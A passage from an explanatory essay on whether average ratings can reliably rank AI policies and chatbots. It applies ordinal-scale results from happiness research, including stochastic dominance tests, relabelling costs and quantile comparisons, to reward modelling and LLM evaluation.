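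The rankings of other pairs of policies are much harder to reverse. In *Comparative Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Education on Platelet-Rich Plasma*, five reviewers rated chatbots' answers to ten questions on a four-category scale. From the worst category to the best, the shares of ratings were 6, 32, 40 and 22 per cent for Gemini and 2, 14, 44 and 40 per cent for ChatGPT 4. With the lowest threshold set at 0 and the highest at 1, the mean is 0.67 for Gemini and 0.89 for ChatGPT 4, and both standard deviations are 0.43. Only an extremely skewed lognormal scale could reverse this order. The order is uncertain mainly because of sampling error, since each chatbot received only 50 ratings and the study found no statistically significant difference between the two.

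Analysts often rule out the reversal by assuming equal spreads. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses an ordered probit for ratings and fixes the error's standard deviation at 1 for every prompt, so two systems' distributions on a single prompt cannot cross. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues, 2026) compares medical answers with an ordered logit in which systems differ only in their centres. Such a model's ranking holds on every latent scale only because the model assumes that no system is more erratic than another.

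### Is a mean the right summary?

Developers usually rank policies by a mean, as the result assumes. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ask when this practice is justified. They start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that a person whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero and unit. For such a rater, that function is the right latent scale to average. In the theorem, that scale comes from choices between lotteries, but raters usually judge single responses, and those judgments show only the order of their preferences.

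Some raters may not have such a scale. One of the four conditions, independence, requires a preference between two systems to hold when we mix the same third system into both. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give a counterexample in which the third system sometimes produces offensive text. Mixing it in could make both mixtures unusable, and a person who had preferred one of the original systems would then be indifferent between the mixtures.

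Researchers seldom discuss these assumptions. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, citing a 2019 survey by Jacopo Amidei and colleagues, report that 31 of 38 papers on text generation that used Likert scales (short ordered scales, usually from 1 to 5) treated the distances between ratings as meaningful. Only one of the papers justified this. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) also credits Amidei and colleagues but gives 68 of 85 papers, apparently because it counts other rating scales too. Both counts are about four in five.

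Some recent papers check whether their results depend on equal steps between ratings. *RbtAct* (2026), on AI-written feedback for scientific papers, reports mean ratings, repeats the comparison with statistics meant for ordinal data, and concludes that its main results don't. One of its tests, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, supports that conclusion less strongly than it might seem, because it ranks the differences between paired ratings by size. Whether the gap between 1 and 3 is larger than the gap between 4 and 5 depends on how we space the categories.

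Average ratings can put two policies in the wrong order even when the steps between ratings are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove this for a rater who measures quality on a scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Suppose policy X always gives responses of quality 3.9, which get a 4, while policy Y gives responses of quality 3.1 and 4.1 equally often, which get a 4 and a 5. Y has the higher average rating (4.5 versus 4) but the lower average quality (3.6 versus 3.9).

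| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Average rating | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Average amount added by rounding | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The order reverses because rounding adds 0.8 more to Y than to X, which outweighs X's lead of 0.3 in quality. Rounding up adds less than one step, so it can only reverse the order of policies whose average qualities are less than a step apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that such small gaps are common, since new systems are often small improvements on old ones. The latent scale stays fixed in this example, so even a developer who knew the right scale would face the problem.

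Disagreement among raters makes the problem less serious. Suppose raters' impressions of a response are spread evenly from half a step below its true quality to half a step above. A response of quality 3.9 then gets a 4 from 60 per cent of raters and a 5 from the rest, which averages 4.4. Y's two responses average 3.6 and 4.6, so X leads again, by 4.4 to 4.1. With this pattern of disagreement, the average rating is exactly half a step above the true quality, except near the ends of the scale. Keeping only the most similar annotations for each item, as NVIDIA did for its HelpSteer2 data, reduces the disagreement and so could bring back some of the rounding error.

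Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ran an experiment in which 90 crowdworkers rated stories by people and by four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. They expected five results, such as a preference for larger models, but average ratings produced only two of them with statistical significance. A protocol in which people compare whole systems directly produced all five. This is limited evidence for reversals, because each larger model still got a higher average than the next smaller one, though two of the three gaps were not significant. The only surprise was that the largest model beat the human writers, when Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had expected a tie.

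Part of the problem may lie in how the ratings are analyzed. Howcroft and Rieser ran simulations in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (2021) and found that ordinal models detect small differences between systems better than methods that treat ratings as interval data.

### Raters do not share thresholds

Bond and Lang assumed a common reporting function for the sake of argument. We can test that assumption for AI outputs by having several raters score the same items, and it usually fails. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions in teams, four raters scored the same 148 submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Different kinds of raters also diverge. In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, which compares scores for the same 40 medical interviews, the educators' average was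 5.18, Gemini 3.0 Pro's was 4.09 and GPT-5.2 Thinking's was 3.68.

If everyone rates every policy, a rater who is stricter by a constant amount doesn't change how the policies compare. The constant lowers every policy's average equally, so it cancels out, as it does in *Too Late to Prune*. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky illustrate the difficulty of combining raters with one person who scores between 0 and 10 and another who scores between 90 and 100. If both rate every policy, this difference doesn't affect the comparison, because the two ranges are equally wide.

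The main difficulty is that raters differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose one rater gives policies A and B average scores of 80 and 40, and two other raters each give A 60 and B 70. Averaged across the three raters, A leads by 67 to 60, although two of them favour B. If the first rater had used a narrower range and given A 65 and B 55, B would lead by 65 to 62.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use a 2003 result by Craig Boutilier to argue that such averages are legitimate if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and on the utility of each. In machine translation, showing every rater a correct and an incorrect translation may meet this condition. Stories and open conversation have no single best response to show.

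Individual thresholds can also differ between raters. *VetScore* (2026) estimates a separate set for each person who scored the potential harm of claims in veterinary answers, and finds that the sets differ substantially. Such a difference acts like a relabelling that only some raters apply, and it can change which policy has the higher average. In *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, junior doctors gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet a higher average than GPT-5 (0.939 against 0.905), while senior doctors put GPT-5 slightly ahead (0.970 against 0.958). Different thresholds could produce this pattern even if both groups judged quality identically, but so could chance or different ideas of what makes a good answer.

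Raters can agree closely even when a scale doesn't work. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits a model to AI raters' scores and estimates thresholds, the points where each category becomes more likely than the one below it. On a working scale, these thresholds rise from one category to the next. The thresholds for the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no overall order, although agreement on the violence item was high (0.758 on a statistic with a maximum of 1). An average over such categories has no clear meaning on any latent scale.

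Modelling the raters can change a ranking. Katoch and colleagues corrected the results of MT-Bench, a benchmark on which AI judges score chatbots, for the position and length of responses and for the judges' leanings. The rank correlation between the corrected and uncorrected orders was 0.80, so about one in ten pairs of models swapped order. These corrections account for differences between judges, but they don't determine which latent scale to use for the average.

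### What developers can do that happiness researchers cannot

A survey respondent can report only their own happiness, but developers can give one rater both policies' responses to the same prompts. If the rater doesn't know which policy produced which response, the same thresholds apply to both. Using the same prompts also helps when thresholds vary between prompts, for instance because raters grade answers to hard questions more leniently. Alalman and colleagues used this design, giving all five systems the same 26 questions and having surgeons rate the answers without knowing which system produced them.

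However, we cannot determine the latent scale by pairing responses, because a policy's mean on any scale depends only on its own distribution of quality, not on how we match its responses with the other policy's. Alalman and colleagues call their two best systems equivalent in accuracy because the average gap between them, 0.08 points, is well within a margin of half a point. But half a point represents a fixed amount of quality only if the steps on the rating scale are equal.

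Developers can also collect many ratings of one response. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gathered 25 ratings for each of 750 responses. Averaging more ratings makes scores more reliable. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, reliability was 0.11 for one physician's rating and 0.38 for the average of five. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 33 physicians.

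Repeated ratings of the same response reveal differences within a category. If 24 of 25 raters give one response a 4 and the last gives it a 5, while another response gets thirteen 4s and twelve 5s, the second is probably better, even though 4 is the most common rating for both. An ordered probit can turn these proportions into distances between responses. Repeated ratings also separate real variation in a policy's responses from disagreement about each response, which a survey with one answer per person cannot do. But the distances are still in units of the raters' error, and the ratings don't show that developers should average on that scale.

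On a fixed budget, a developer who collects several ratings of each output to learn about the scale gives up some precision in the ranking. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, collected 1,500 ratings of summaries from 60 people for each of two aspects of quality. They found that, for the same budget, one rating each for more summaries compares systems more reliably than several ratings of fewer summaries.

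Their data also show that repeatable results are little evidence that a scale's steps are right. Agreement on the coherence of single summaries was low (0.22), but when they split the ratings into two independent halves, the systems' average scores correlated at 0.96. Both halves used the same seven labels with equal steps between them, so if those steps are wrong, both halves share the error.

Finally, developers can redesign the scale. Adding categories narrows the range of quality within each one, and merging categories can repair a scale whose thresholds are out of order. But every redesign also creates a new reporting function. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) changed the scoring procedure for four AI raters, and their average scores shifted by 22 to 46 points out of 100. One policy's score under the old procedure therefore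 can't be compared with another's under the new one.

### The scale each training method assumes

Training a policy on a reward model requires a number for every response, so every method of learning from ratings must have some basis for setting the distances between rewards.

| Method | What the training uses from the ratings | What sets the distances |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the labels | The number of the category | The codes, with equal steps |
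| Regression on a logarithm | The number of the category | A formula with shrinking steps |
| Classification with boundaries | The category | Boundaries that depend on the mix of ratings |
| Rank loss | The order of the categories | The network and how it is trained |
| Ordinal probabilistic reward | Which of two responses is better | The numbers used to summarise the result |

HelpSteer2's regression on its codes assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, which is at least easy to see and change. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* instead sets the target reward to the logarithm of 1 plus a multiple of the summed rating, so each step up the scale adds less reward than the one before. The paper uses this form because it compresses large ratings and keeps training stable. Those are sound engineering reasons, but they are not evidence about what raters value. The experiments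 could not provide that evidence either, because they used synthetic ratings of simulated robots.

Rating-based reinforcement learning, which Devin White and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats ratings as classes. It rescales the predicted total reward of a behaviour, G, to lie between 0 and 1, and divides this range with boundaries B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on. The probability of class i is proportional to exp(−k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁)), where k is a constant. Dividing the probabilities of two neighbouring classes and taking the logarithm gives:

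log(P(class i + 1) / P(class i)) = k(Bᵢ₊₂ − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁)

The two classes are equally likely when G is at the boundary between them, and the log odds change linearly with G. The method thus assumes a scale on which this relationship is linear, much as the ordered logit assumes a scale on which the error is logistic.

The method places the boundaries so that the predicted classes have the same proportions as the human ones, so the boundaries depend on the mix of ratings in the data. Suppose the predicted totals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people rate half the behaviours bad, a quarter neutral and a quarter good. The inner boundaries are then 0.5 and 0.75. If the data instead contain 80 per cent bad behaviours and 10 per cent of each other kind, the boundaries move to 0.8 and 0.9. This changes the distances between rewards even if nobody changes their mind about any behaviour. Kharyal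 and colleagues add that training pulls behaviours in the same class towards the midpoint of that class, which hides differences between them.

Their own method, R4, published in January 2026, does not use boundaries. It draws one behaviour from each class, ranks these by predicted total reward, and penalises squared differences between the ranks and the classes. If it draws a bad, a neutral and a good behaviour, predicted totals of 1, 2 and 3 give the right ranks, and so do totals of 1, 2 and 300. The person's true reward function is always among the solutions. Kharyal and colleagues show that the method with boundaries does not guarantee this. However, the solution that training reaches depends partly on the network's design and starting point.

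In robot control, the total reward is a sum over many steps. This limits which nonlinear changes can be made to the scale, because the exponential of a sum is generally not a sum of step-by-step rewards. The limit doesn't apply to a reward model that gives a whole written answer a single score.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), from February, gives each response a probability for every rating on a whole-number scale. It learns from pairs in which people chose one response and rejected the other, by raising the probability that the chosen response has the higher rating:

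P(chosen rates higher) = Σ P(chosen has rating s) · P(rejected has a rating below s)

The sum runs over all ratings s. This formula uses only the order of the ratings, so replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 10 leaves it unchanged. An optional further stage uses the labels good, normal and bad to steer each response into a region of the scale, but the designers decide how wide each region is. A developer who then averages the whole-number ratings to get one reward per response is again treating the steps between ratings as equal.

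If a reward model predicts a probability for each rating instead of outputting a single number, a developer can test whether a ranking depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings. The developer can assign the ratings different numbers, keeping their order, then recompute each response's average without retraining and see whether two policies swap places. This test is only as reliable as the learned probabilities, and training on pairwise choices doesn't ensure that they match the ratings people would give.

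## Which policy comparisons hold on every scale

Renumbering the categories and recomputing the averages shows only whether that one set of numbers reverses a ranking. One policy's mean is at least as high as another's on every increasing scale exactly when its distribution of quality has first-order stochastic dominance over the other's, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach or exceed every quality level. This follows from the earlier formula for the difference between two means. Without dominance, the other policy is more likely to reach or exceed some level, and a scale that rises steeply there and is nearly flat elsewhere gives that policy the higher mean.

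In many pairs of policies, neither dominates the other. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) combined eight automatic metrics into one score per response and compared language models on 5,000 samples. The models' scores showed no clear order when plotted by percentile.

### The test on rating categories

Ratings don't show the whole distribution of quality, but they do show the share of responses at or below each category. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, the study of happiness regressions mentioned earlier, gives a test that uses only these shares. The paper proves that no relabelling can change the sign of a difference if and only if the difference in these shares has the same sign at every cut between categories (four cuts on a five-point scale).

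Suppose raters give policies P and Q the following ratings, in per cent:

| Rating | P | Q | P, at or below | Q, at or below | Q's lead above this rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| 4 | 45 | 40 | 85 | 70 | +15 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With the usual labels, Q has the higher mean, 3.77 against 3.63. But Q has more responses than P at the bottom as well as at the top, so the leads in the last column change sign. If d₁ is the gap between the two lowest labels, d₂ the next gap up, and so on, then:

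mean of Q − mean of P = −0.06 d₁ − 0.05 d₂ + 0.10 d₃ + 0.15 d₄

When every gap is 1, this gives Q's lead of 0.14. If the top two gaps stay at 1 and the bottom two grow equally, P takes the lead once each of the bottom gaps exceeds 0.25/0.11, or about 2.3. For example, with the labels 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9, P averages 7.39 and Q averages 7.31.

A smoother scale can also reverse the order. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) considers scales on which each gap is a constant multiple of the one below. The policies here tie when that multiple is about 0.68, making the bottom gap a little over three times the top one. There is exactly one such multiple because the leads change sign only once. If they changed sign twice, there might be none, although a less regular set of labels would still reverse the order. A developer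 who tries only one family of scales can therefore miss a reversal that the test on the cuts would reveal.

The shares are estimates, so a crossing may be due to chance. With 200 independent ratings of each policy, the difference at the lowest cut (2 versus 8 per cent) is about 2.8 standard errors, but the difference at the next cut is about 1.5. The test can also be run with regressions, one per cut, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* extends it to models with fixed effects. Developers could use these to adjust for differences between prompts or raters.

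Some real comparisons hold on every scale, including one from the study of chatbots' answers about platelet-rich plasma. A smaller share of ChatGPT 4's ratings than of Gemini's fell in the lowest category (2 against 6 per cent), the lowest two (16 against 38) and the lowest three (60 against 78). ChatGPT 4's average is therefore higher whatever increasing numbers we give the four categories, although, as noted earlier, this order could still be due to chance.

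In happiness research, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* applied the test to 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers. About 60 per cent of them change sign under some relabelling of the scale, so about 40 per cent pass. Most of the estimates are for control variables that the papers did not print.

### What a crossing reveals about the policies

Kaiser and Vendrik attribute reversals to effects that differ across the distribution, as when something makes some people happier and others less happy. They suggest adding variables to the model to account for the difference. For AI policies, the natural variable to add is the type of prompt.

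Suppose that a fifth of the prompts above are hard. The table splits the same ratings by difficulty, as percentages of all prompts.

| Rating | P, hard | Q, hard | P, other | Q, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 43 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

At every cut, P is now ahead or level on hard prompts and Q is ahead or level on the others, so no relabelling can reverse either result. A developer who can send hard prompts to P and the rest to Q doesn't need to know the scale, but one who must pick a single policy still does, because that choice depends on how to trade quality on hard prompts against quality on the others.

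The cuts also limit what we can conclude about the relative size of two improvements. Suppose one update beats the old policy by 2, 4, 10 and 15 percentage points at the four cuts, and another beats it by 1, 4, 5 and 5. The ratios are 2, 1, 2 and 3. A result in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* implies that the first update's gain in mean rating is between one and three times the second's, whatever the labels. Assuming equal steps between ratings narrows this range to a single ratio, about 2.07.

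### Relabelling and variation within categories

Passing the test rules out a reversal by relabelling, but not the reversals in Bond and Lang's theorem, which can come from differences in happiness among people who gave the same answer. Fabian et al. (2024) point out that Bond and Lang make separate arguments about the numbers on the categories and about the variation inside them.

Merging rating categories can hide a possible reversal. Suppose raters had judged P and Q on a three-point scale that combined ratings 1, 2 and 3 into "poor". P would have 40 per cent poor, 45 per cent good and 15 per cent excellent, and Q would have 30, 40 and 30. Q is ahead at both cuts, so no increasing set of values for the three categories can put P first. But with the five-point ratings of the same responses, P leads on some scales, because Q's poor responses are worse than P's.

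A formula separates the two effects. Let pₖ and qₖ be the policies' shares in category k, and let aₖ and bₖ be the average latent quality of P's and Q's responses in that category. Then:

mean of Q − mean of P = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) · aₖ + Σ qₖ · (bₖ − aₖ)

If Q passes the test on the cuts, the first sum can't be negative, because the averages aₖ rise from one category to the next. The second sum covers differences within categories, which the ratings don't show. In the merged example, equal steps on the original scale give sums of 0.28 and −0.14, so Q leads by 0.14. The labels 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9 give sums of 0.34 and −0.42, so P leads by 0.08.

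Kaiser and Vendrik consider such reversals "highly speculative" when every cut favours the same group. A reversal would then require an opposite effect in an extreme tail, where it would not show up in the answers. A normal distribution always has such a tail because it has no upper or lower limit, while human happiness is presumably limited by biology.

Bond and Lang had already noted in 2014 that the distributions in their three examples would still cross if happiness were spread evenly over a bounded range, although other bounded examples would not. Their main argument, that more spread-out answers are evidence of longer tails, would have worked for P and Q. In a normal model fitted to the three merged categories, Q has the larger standard deviation (0.95 against 0.78) and P is ahead in roughly the lowest 4 per cent.

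But the inference can also go badly wrong. In another of Bond and Lang's examples, 55 per cent of both groups are "not too happy". The rest of group A are "very happy", and the rest of group B are only "pretty happy". Because nobody in A is in the middle category, a normal distribution can match A's answers only as its spread grows without limit, and its mean then falls towards minus infinity. The model therefore estimates that A is infinitely unhappy, although A's answers are at least as high as B's. Bond and Lang use the example to explain why normal models give perverse results, but it is also a good reason not to trust a fitted tail when a middle category is nearly empty. The fitted model that put Gemini behind GPT-4o on electrocardiogram explanations had a milder version of this problem.

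Kaiser and Vendrik are right that category shares alone are weak evidence of a reversal in the tail. But a lack of evidence for a reversal doesn't show that the ranking is safe to rely on, especially when a bad response can do serious harm.

### The assumption that closes the gap

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* states the assumption needed to draw conclusions about latent quality from ratings. Differences within categories must either favour the same group as differences between categories or be too small to outweigh them. In the formula above, the second sum must be positive or smaller in absolute value than the first.

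This is close to assuming the answer, because it is equivalent to saying that at least one numbering of the categories gives the right sign. The test on the cuts then extends that sign to every other numbering. The assumption is useful because it shows what to check. The paper describes a way it could fail, in which a treatment lifts a few people into a higher category but makes most of the others slightly less happy without changing their category. A training run could do the same to a policy. If 5 per cent of responses gain 0.1 and cross a threshold while the other 95 per cent lose 0.1 without crossing one, the ratings improve but average quality falls by 0.09.

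The researchers tested the assumption by asking people in the United Kingdom to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then say where they stood within the category they had chosen. Using the finer answers instead of the whole numbers barely changed the estimated effects of age, income, unemployment and other characteristics. In three other datasets, only 2 of 42 estimates showed signs of a violation. This is encouraging for eleven-point scales, but the categories of a three-point scale are much wider. The main test also assumes the finer scale is linear, although a separate worst-case analysis of mildly curved scales found no clear violations.

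We can run a rough version of this test on rated AI outputs by merging neighbouring categories and checking whether the original ratings within each merged category favour the same policy. In the platelet-rich plasma study, the two lowest categories together contain 19 of Gemini's ratings and 8 of ChatGPT 4's. Three of Gemini's 19 (16 per cent) were in the worst category, compared with one of ChatGPT 4's 8 (12.5 per cent). In the top two categories, 20 of ChatGPT 4's 42 ratings were in the best one (48 per cent), compared with 11 of Gemini's 31 (35 per cent). Both differences favour ChatGPT 4, as the assumption requires, but the bottom two categories contain far too few ratings to be conclusive.

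With equal steps, ChatGPT 4 leads by 0.44 in that study. By the formula, differences within the lowest category alone could reverse that lead only if ChatGPT 4's one answer there were 22 steps worse than the average of Gemini's three. Such a gap is hard to imagine for a leaflet-style question about a joint injection, but easier to imagine for a question about a drug overdose, where one answer could be useless and another fatal.

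Developers can check this because they have the responses. They can show raters pairs of responses with the same rating, one from each policy, and ask which is better without revealing the source. If Q's responses dominate P's within every category, and Q is also ahead or level at every cut, then Q dominates P in latent quality and leads on every scale. Dominance within a category implies that Q's responses win at least half of these comparisons, apart from sampling error, so a lower win rate refutes dominance but a higher one doesn't prove it. For the lowest category, it may be more useful to have experts read all the responses and judge how much harm each could do.

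### The Easterlin paradox analysed both ways

The two approaches give different results for the Easterlin paradox in the United States. Kaiser and Vendrik reanalysed the same three-category American survey data from 1973 to 2006. When national income per head doubles, the share of people who are "very happy" falls by about 3.7 percentage points, and the share who are "not too happy" falls by about 1.8. The first change lowers average happiness and the second raises it, so relabelling the categories can change the sign of the relationship between income and average happiness.

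When "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are scored 1, 2 and 3, average happiness falls as income rises. The trend disappears if the gap between the first two categories is 2.11 times the gap between the last two, and it reverses at higher ratios. Bond and Lang's method, which allows happiness to vary within categories, gives a similar threshold of 1.95.

The methods give different results on statistical significance. Under relabelling, no set of labels makes the relation significantly positive. Even the most favourable labels, which treat "pretty happy" and "very happy" as equal, give a p-value of 0.13. Bond and Lang's lognormal scales make the relation significantly positive at c = −2.25. Kaiser and Vendrik get −4.34 after allowing for correlation between the errors of nearby years, and they consider such a scale much too extreme to be plausible, because each step would be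 only about a hundredth the size of the one below.

The negative relation isn't significant with equal steps either. It becomes significant only when the upper step is about 3.4 times the lower one. For most labels, the data are consistent with no relation, which is the paradox's claim. A reversal of sign matters less when neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, and the same applies to a reversal between two policies whose averages are nearly equal.

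### Measures of near-dominance

Since exact dominance is rare, some researchers measure how close one policy comes to dominating another. Nitsure and colleagues compare two models' scores at each percentile, square the differences, and compute the share of the total that comes from percentiles where a given model scores lower. When only two models are compared, the one with the smaller share ranks first.

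Exact dominance doesn't depend on the scale, but this proportion does, because it uses the sizes of the gaps. In the five-point example with equal steps, 31 per cent of the total counts against Q, so Q ranks first. If the bottom two steps are twice as wide as the top two, 64 per cent counts against Q, so P ranks first. Q still has the higher mean on that scale, so this measure is more sensitive to the scale than the mean.

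*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar measure into training. A cost model scores how harmful each response is. Earlier methods limited only the average cost, which can hide rare but severe harms. The paper's method compares the new policy's cost with a reference policy's at every percentile, adds up the gaps where the new policy's is lower, and requires the total to reach a set level. In the experiments, this made responses less harmful than limiting the average did, while helpfulness stayed competitive.

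However, this requirement is weaker than dominance. It does not count percentiles where the new policy is worse, so a policy could meet it by improving most responses even if its worst 1 per cent became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not guarantee dominance.

Another approach, second-order stochastic dominance, uses fewer scales. It requires one policy to lead only on scales that never get steeper towards the top relative to a chosen starting scale. This suits a developer who is sure that avoiding bad responses matters at least as much as improving good ones. Nitsure and colleagues found that it ranked their models more clearly. It doesn't settle the order of P and Q, because Q leads when the steps between ratings are equal and P leads when they shrink fast enough towards the top.

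### Medians and other quantiles

If Q's median response is better than P's, it stays better on every increasing scale, because changing between such scales doesn't change the order of the responses. The same is true of any other quantile, such as the 5th percentile.

Kaplan and Zhao (2025), in *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data*, use this to draw conclusions from category shares without assuming a shape for the latent distribution. In the five-point example, both medians fall in category 4, so we can't tell which policy has the better median response. But P's response at the 5th percentile has a rating of 2 and Q's has a rating of 1, so P's must be better in latent quality too. By the same reasoning:

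- P is better from just above the 2nd to the 8th percentile, and from just above the 10th to the 15th.
- Q is better from just above the 30th to the 40th percentile, and from just above the 70th to the 85th.
- The ratings don't settle the order at any other percentile.

These conclusions require raters to use the same thresholds for both policies, which blind rating helps to ensure. Conclusions that favour Q would also hold if raters had been more lenient towards P, since that would only have made P look better than it was. Kaplan and Zhao provide a method for finding percentiles at which one group is better at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 per cent.

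Q's 5th percentile is lower than P's and its 80th is higher, so the distance between these percentiles is larger for Q on every scale. Bond and Lang needed a normal model to infer a difference in spread from three categories, but here we can see one directly in the ratings, at least between these percentiles.

Quantiles can miss rare disasters. If one response in 200 is dangerous, the median, the 5th percentile and even the 1st percentile may be the same as for a policy that is never dangerous. Developers who worry about such responses can compare the share in the lowest category (8 per cent for Q and 2 per cent for P), which also doesn't depend on the labels. But this share counts all responses in the category equally, and a small share takes many ratings to estimate. At a rate of one in 200, a sample of 200 responses contains no dangerous ones about 37 per cent of the time.

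### The chance of a better response

Another measure that ignores the scale is the probability that a random response from one policy has a higher rating than a random response from the other. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) used this probability, counting ties as half a win, to train policies on rewards that can be ranked but have no numerical size. The results were comparable to training with numerical rewards on several standard test problems.

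In the five-point example, Q's response has the higher rating in 43.1 per cent of comparisons, P's in 29.1 per cent, and they tie in 27.7 per cent. Counting ties as half, Q scores 57 per cent. Relabelling the categories can't change this score, but responses in the same category can still differ in quality. If P's response were better in every tie, P would win 56.9 per cent of the time, so the ratings aren't enough to tell which policy is more likely to give the better response. They would be enough only if one policy had the higher rating in more than half of all comparisons.

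Zap and colleagues motivate their approach with a medical example in which an average lets enough cured patients make up for a death. The probability of winning has a worse form of this problem. Suppose one treatment policy cures 60 per cent of patients and kills the rest, while another always produces a partial recovery. The first wins 60 per cent of comparisons, however bad death is judged to be. With an average, a developer could at least give death a very low number. Zap and colleagues suggest that policies can be designed to avoid the lowest category completely, but that is a separate rule that does not follow from the measure.

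Winning probabilities can also form cycles. Suppose three policies give responses with the following qualities, each equally likely:

| Policy | Qualities | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B | 5 of 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C | 5 of 9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A | 5 of 9 |

Each policy beats the next, and the last beats the first, so no ranking agrees with all three results. This cycle holds on every increasing scale because the result of each comparison depends only on the order of the nine values. The policies' means are all 5 on this scale, but on other scales any of the three can have the highest mean.

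One way to resolve a cycle is to rank policies by their Borda score, which is a policy's average chance of beating each of the others. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) includes this score among several ways of ranking language models. The score always gives an order or a tie, and here all three policies tie at one half.

However, the order depends on which other policies are in the comparison, even when no responses change. If we add an exact copy of B, A rises to 0.52 and comes first, and C falls to 0.48 and comes last. If we add a copy of A instead, C comes first and B last.

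Average win rates can also favour a policy with serious failures. Nitsure and colleagues found that Flan-T5 ranked close to last by every dominance-based measure but sixth by average win rate. They attribute the higher rank to its failures having too little influence on the average. Frauen and colleagues conclude from voting theory that no single ranking method is best in every respect, so a developer has to decide which properties matter before comparing policies.

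## Which readings of a rating scale are reasonable

When the distributions of two policies cross, some scale reverses their order, but it may be a scale that no rater would recognise. Whether the reversal matters depends on which scales we accept. We could accept every increasing scale, accept only scales whose steps are close enough to equal, or ask raters how far apart the categories are and accept scales that resemble their answers.

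Bond and Lang take the first position when they call the alternative scales "equally defensible from the data". This is correct as a statement about the ratings, but it treats equal steps as no more reasonable than a scale on which nearly all the difference between the worst and best responses lies between a 4 and a 5. Few people who have used a rating scale would accept that. Bond and Lang also explain why it is hard to justify a limit on which scales count as reasonable. Our beliefs about which distributions of happiness are plausible depend partly on how much happiness we think extra income brings, which is what happiness research is supposed to find out. Measuring how raters use the scale could give the limit an independent basis.

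### A cost for unequal steps

The economists Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur propose such a limit in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, which they revised in June 2026. They give each scale a cost between 0 and 1. Equal steps cost 0, and a scale that puts its whole range into a single step costs 1. In between, the cost is:

C = standard deviation of the steps / largest standard deviation they could have

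To compute the cost, we divide each step between neighboring labels by the total range, so that the steps add up to 1, and then divide their standard deviation by its largest possible value. With K categories, that value is √(K − 2)/(K − 1), or 0.433 for five categories. The labels 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9, which put policy P ahead of policy Q in the five-point example, have steps of 3, 3, 1 and 1, or 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125 as shares of the range. The standard deviation of these shares is 0.125, so the cost is 0.125/0.433, or about 0.29.

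Halving every step's deviation from the average halves the cost, so Kaiser and Lepinteur describe a scale with a cost of 0.1 as 10 per cent non-linear. The cost does not depend on where on the scale the wide steps are. They justify this by the lack of evidence about where people put the wide steps, and accept that such evidence could make a different measure necessary.

They also derive the cheapest possible reversal. Let D be one policy's lead in mean rating with equal steps, and V the variance of its leads at the K − 1 cuts between categories. As long as every step stays positive, the result is:

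lowest cost of a reversal = D / ((K − 1) · √((K − 2) · V))

Reversing a ranking takes more uneven spacing between labels when the overall lead is large, and less when the leads vary a lot from cut to cut. In the five-point example, Q's lead is 0.14, and its leads at the four cuts are −0.06, −0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Their variance is about 0.0084, which gives an unevenness score of 0.22 for a reversal. At that score, the labels 1, 2.39, 3.75, 4.48 and 5 tie the two policies, and any further bending in the same direction puts P ahead. Putting the same four steps in the opposite order keeps the score at 0.22 but doubles Q's lead to 0.28.

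### How people space the categories

To find out which readings of a scale are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then saw a line with a slider for each number. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed at the ends, and respondents moved the others until the distances between the numbers matched how they had understood the scale. The movable sliders started at random positions so that the layout wouldn't suggest equal steps, and respondents had to spend at least a minute on the task.

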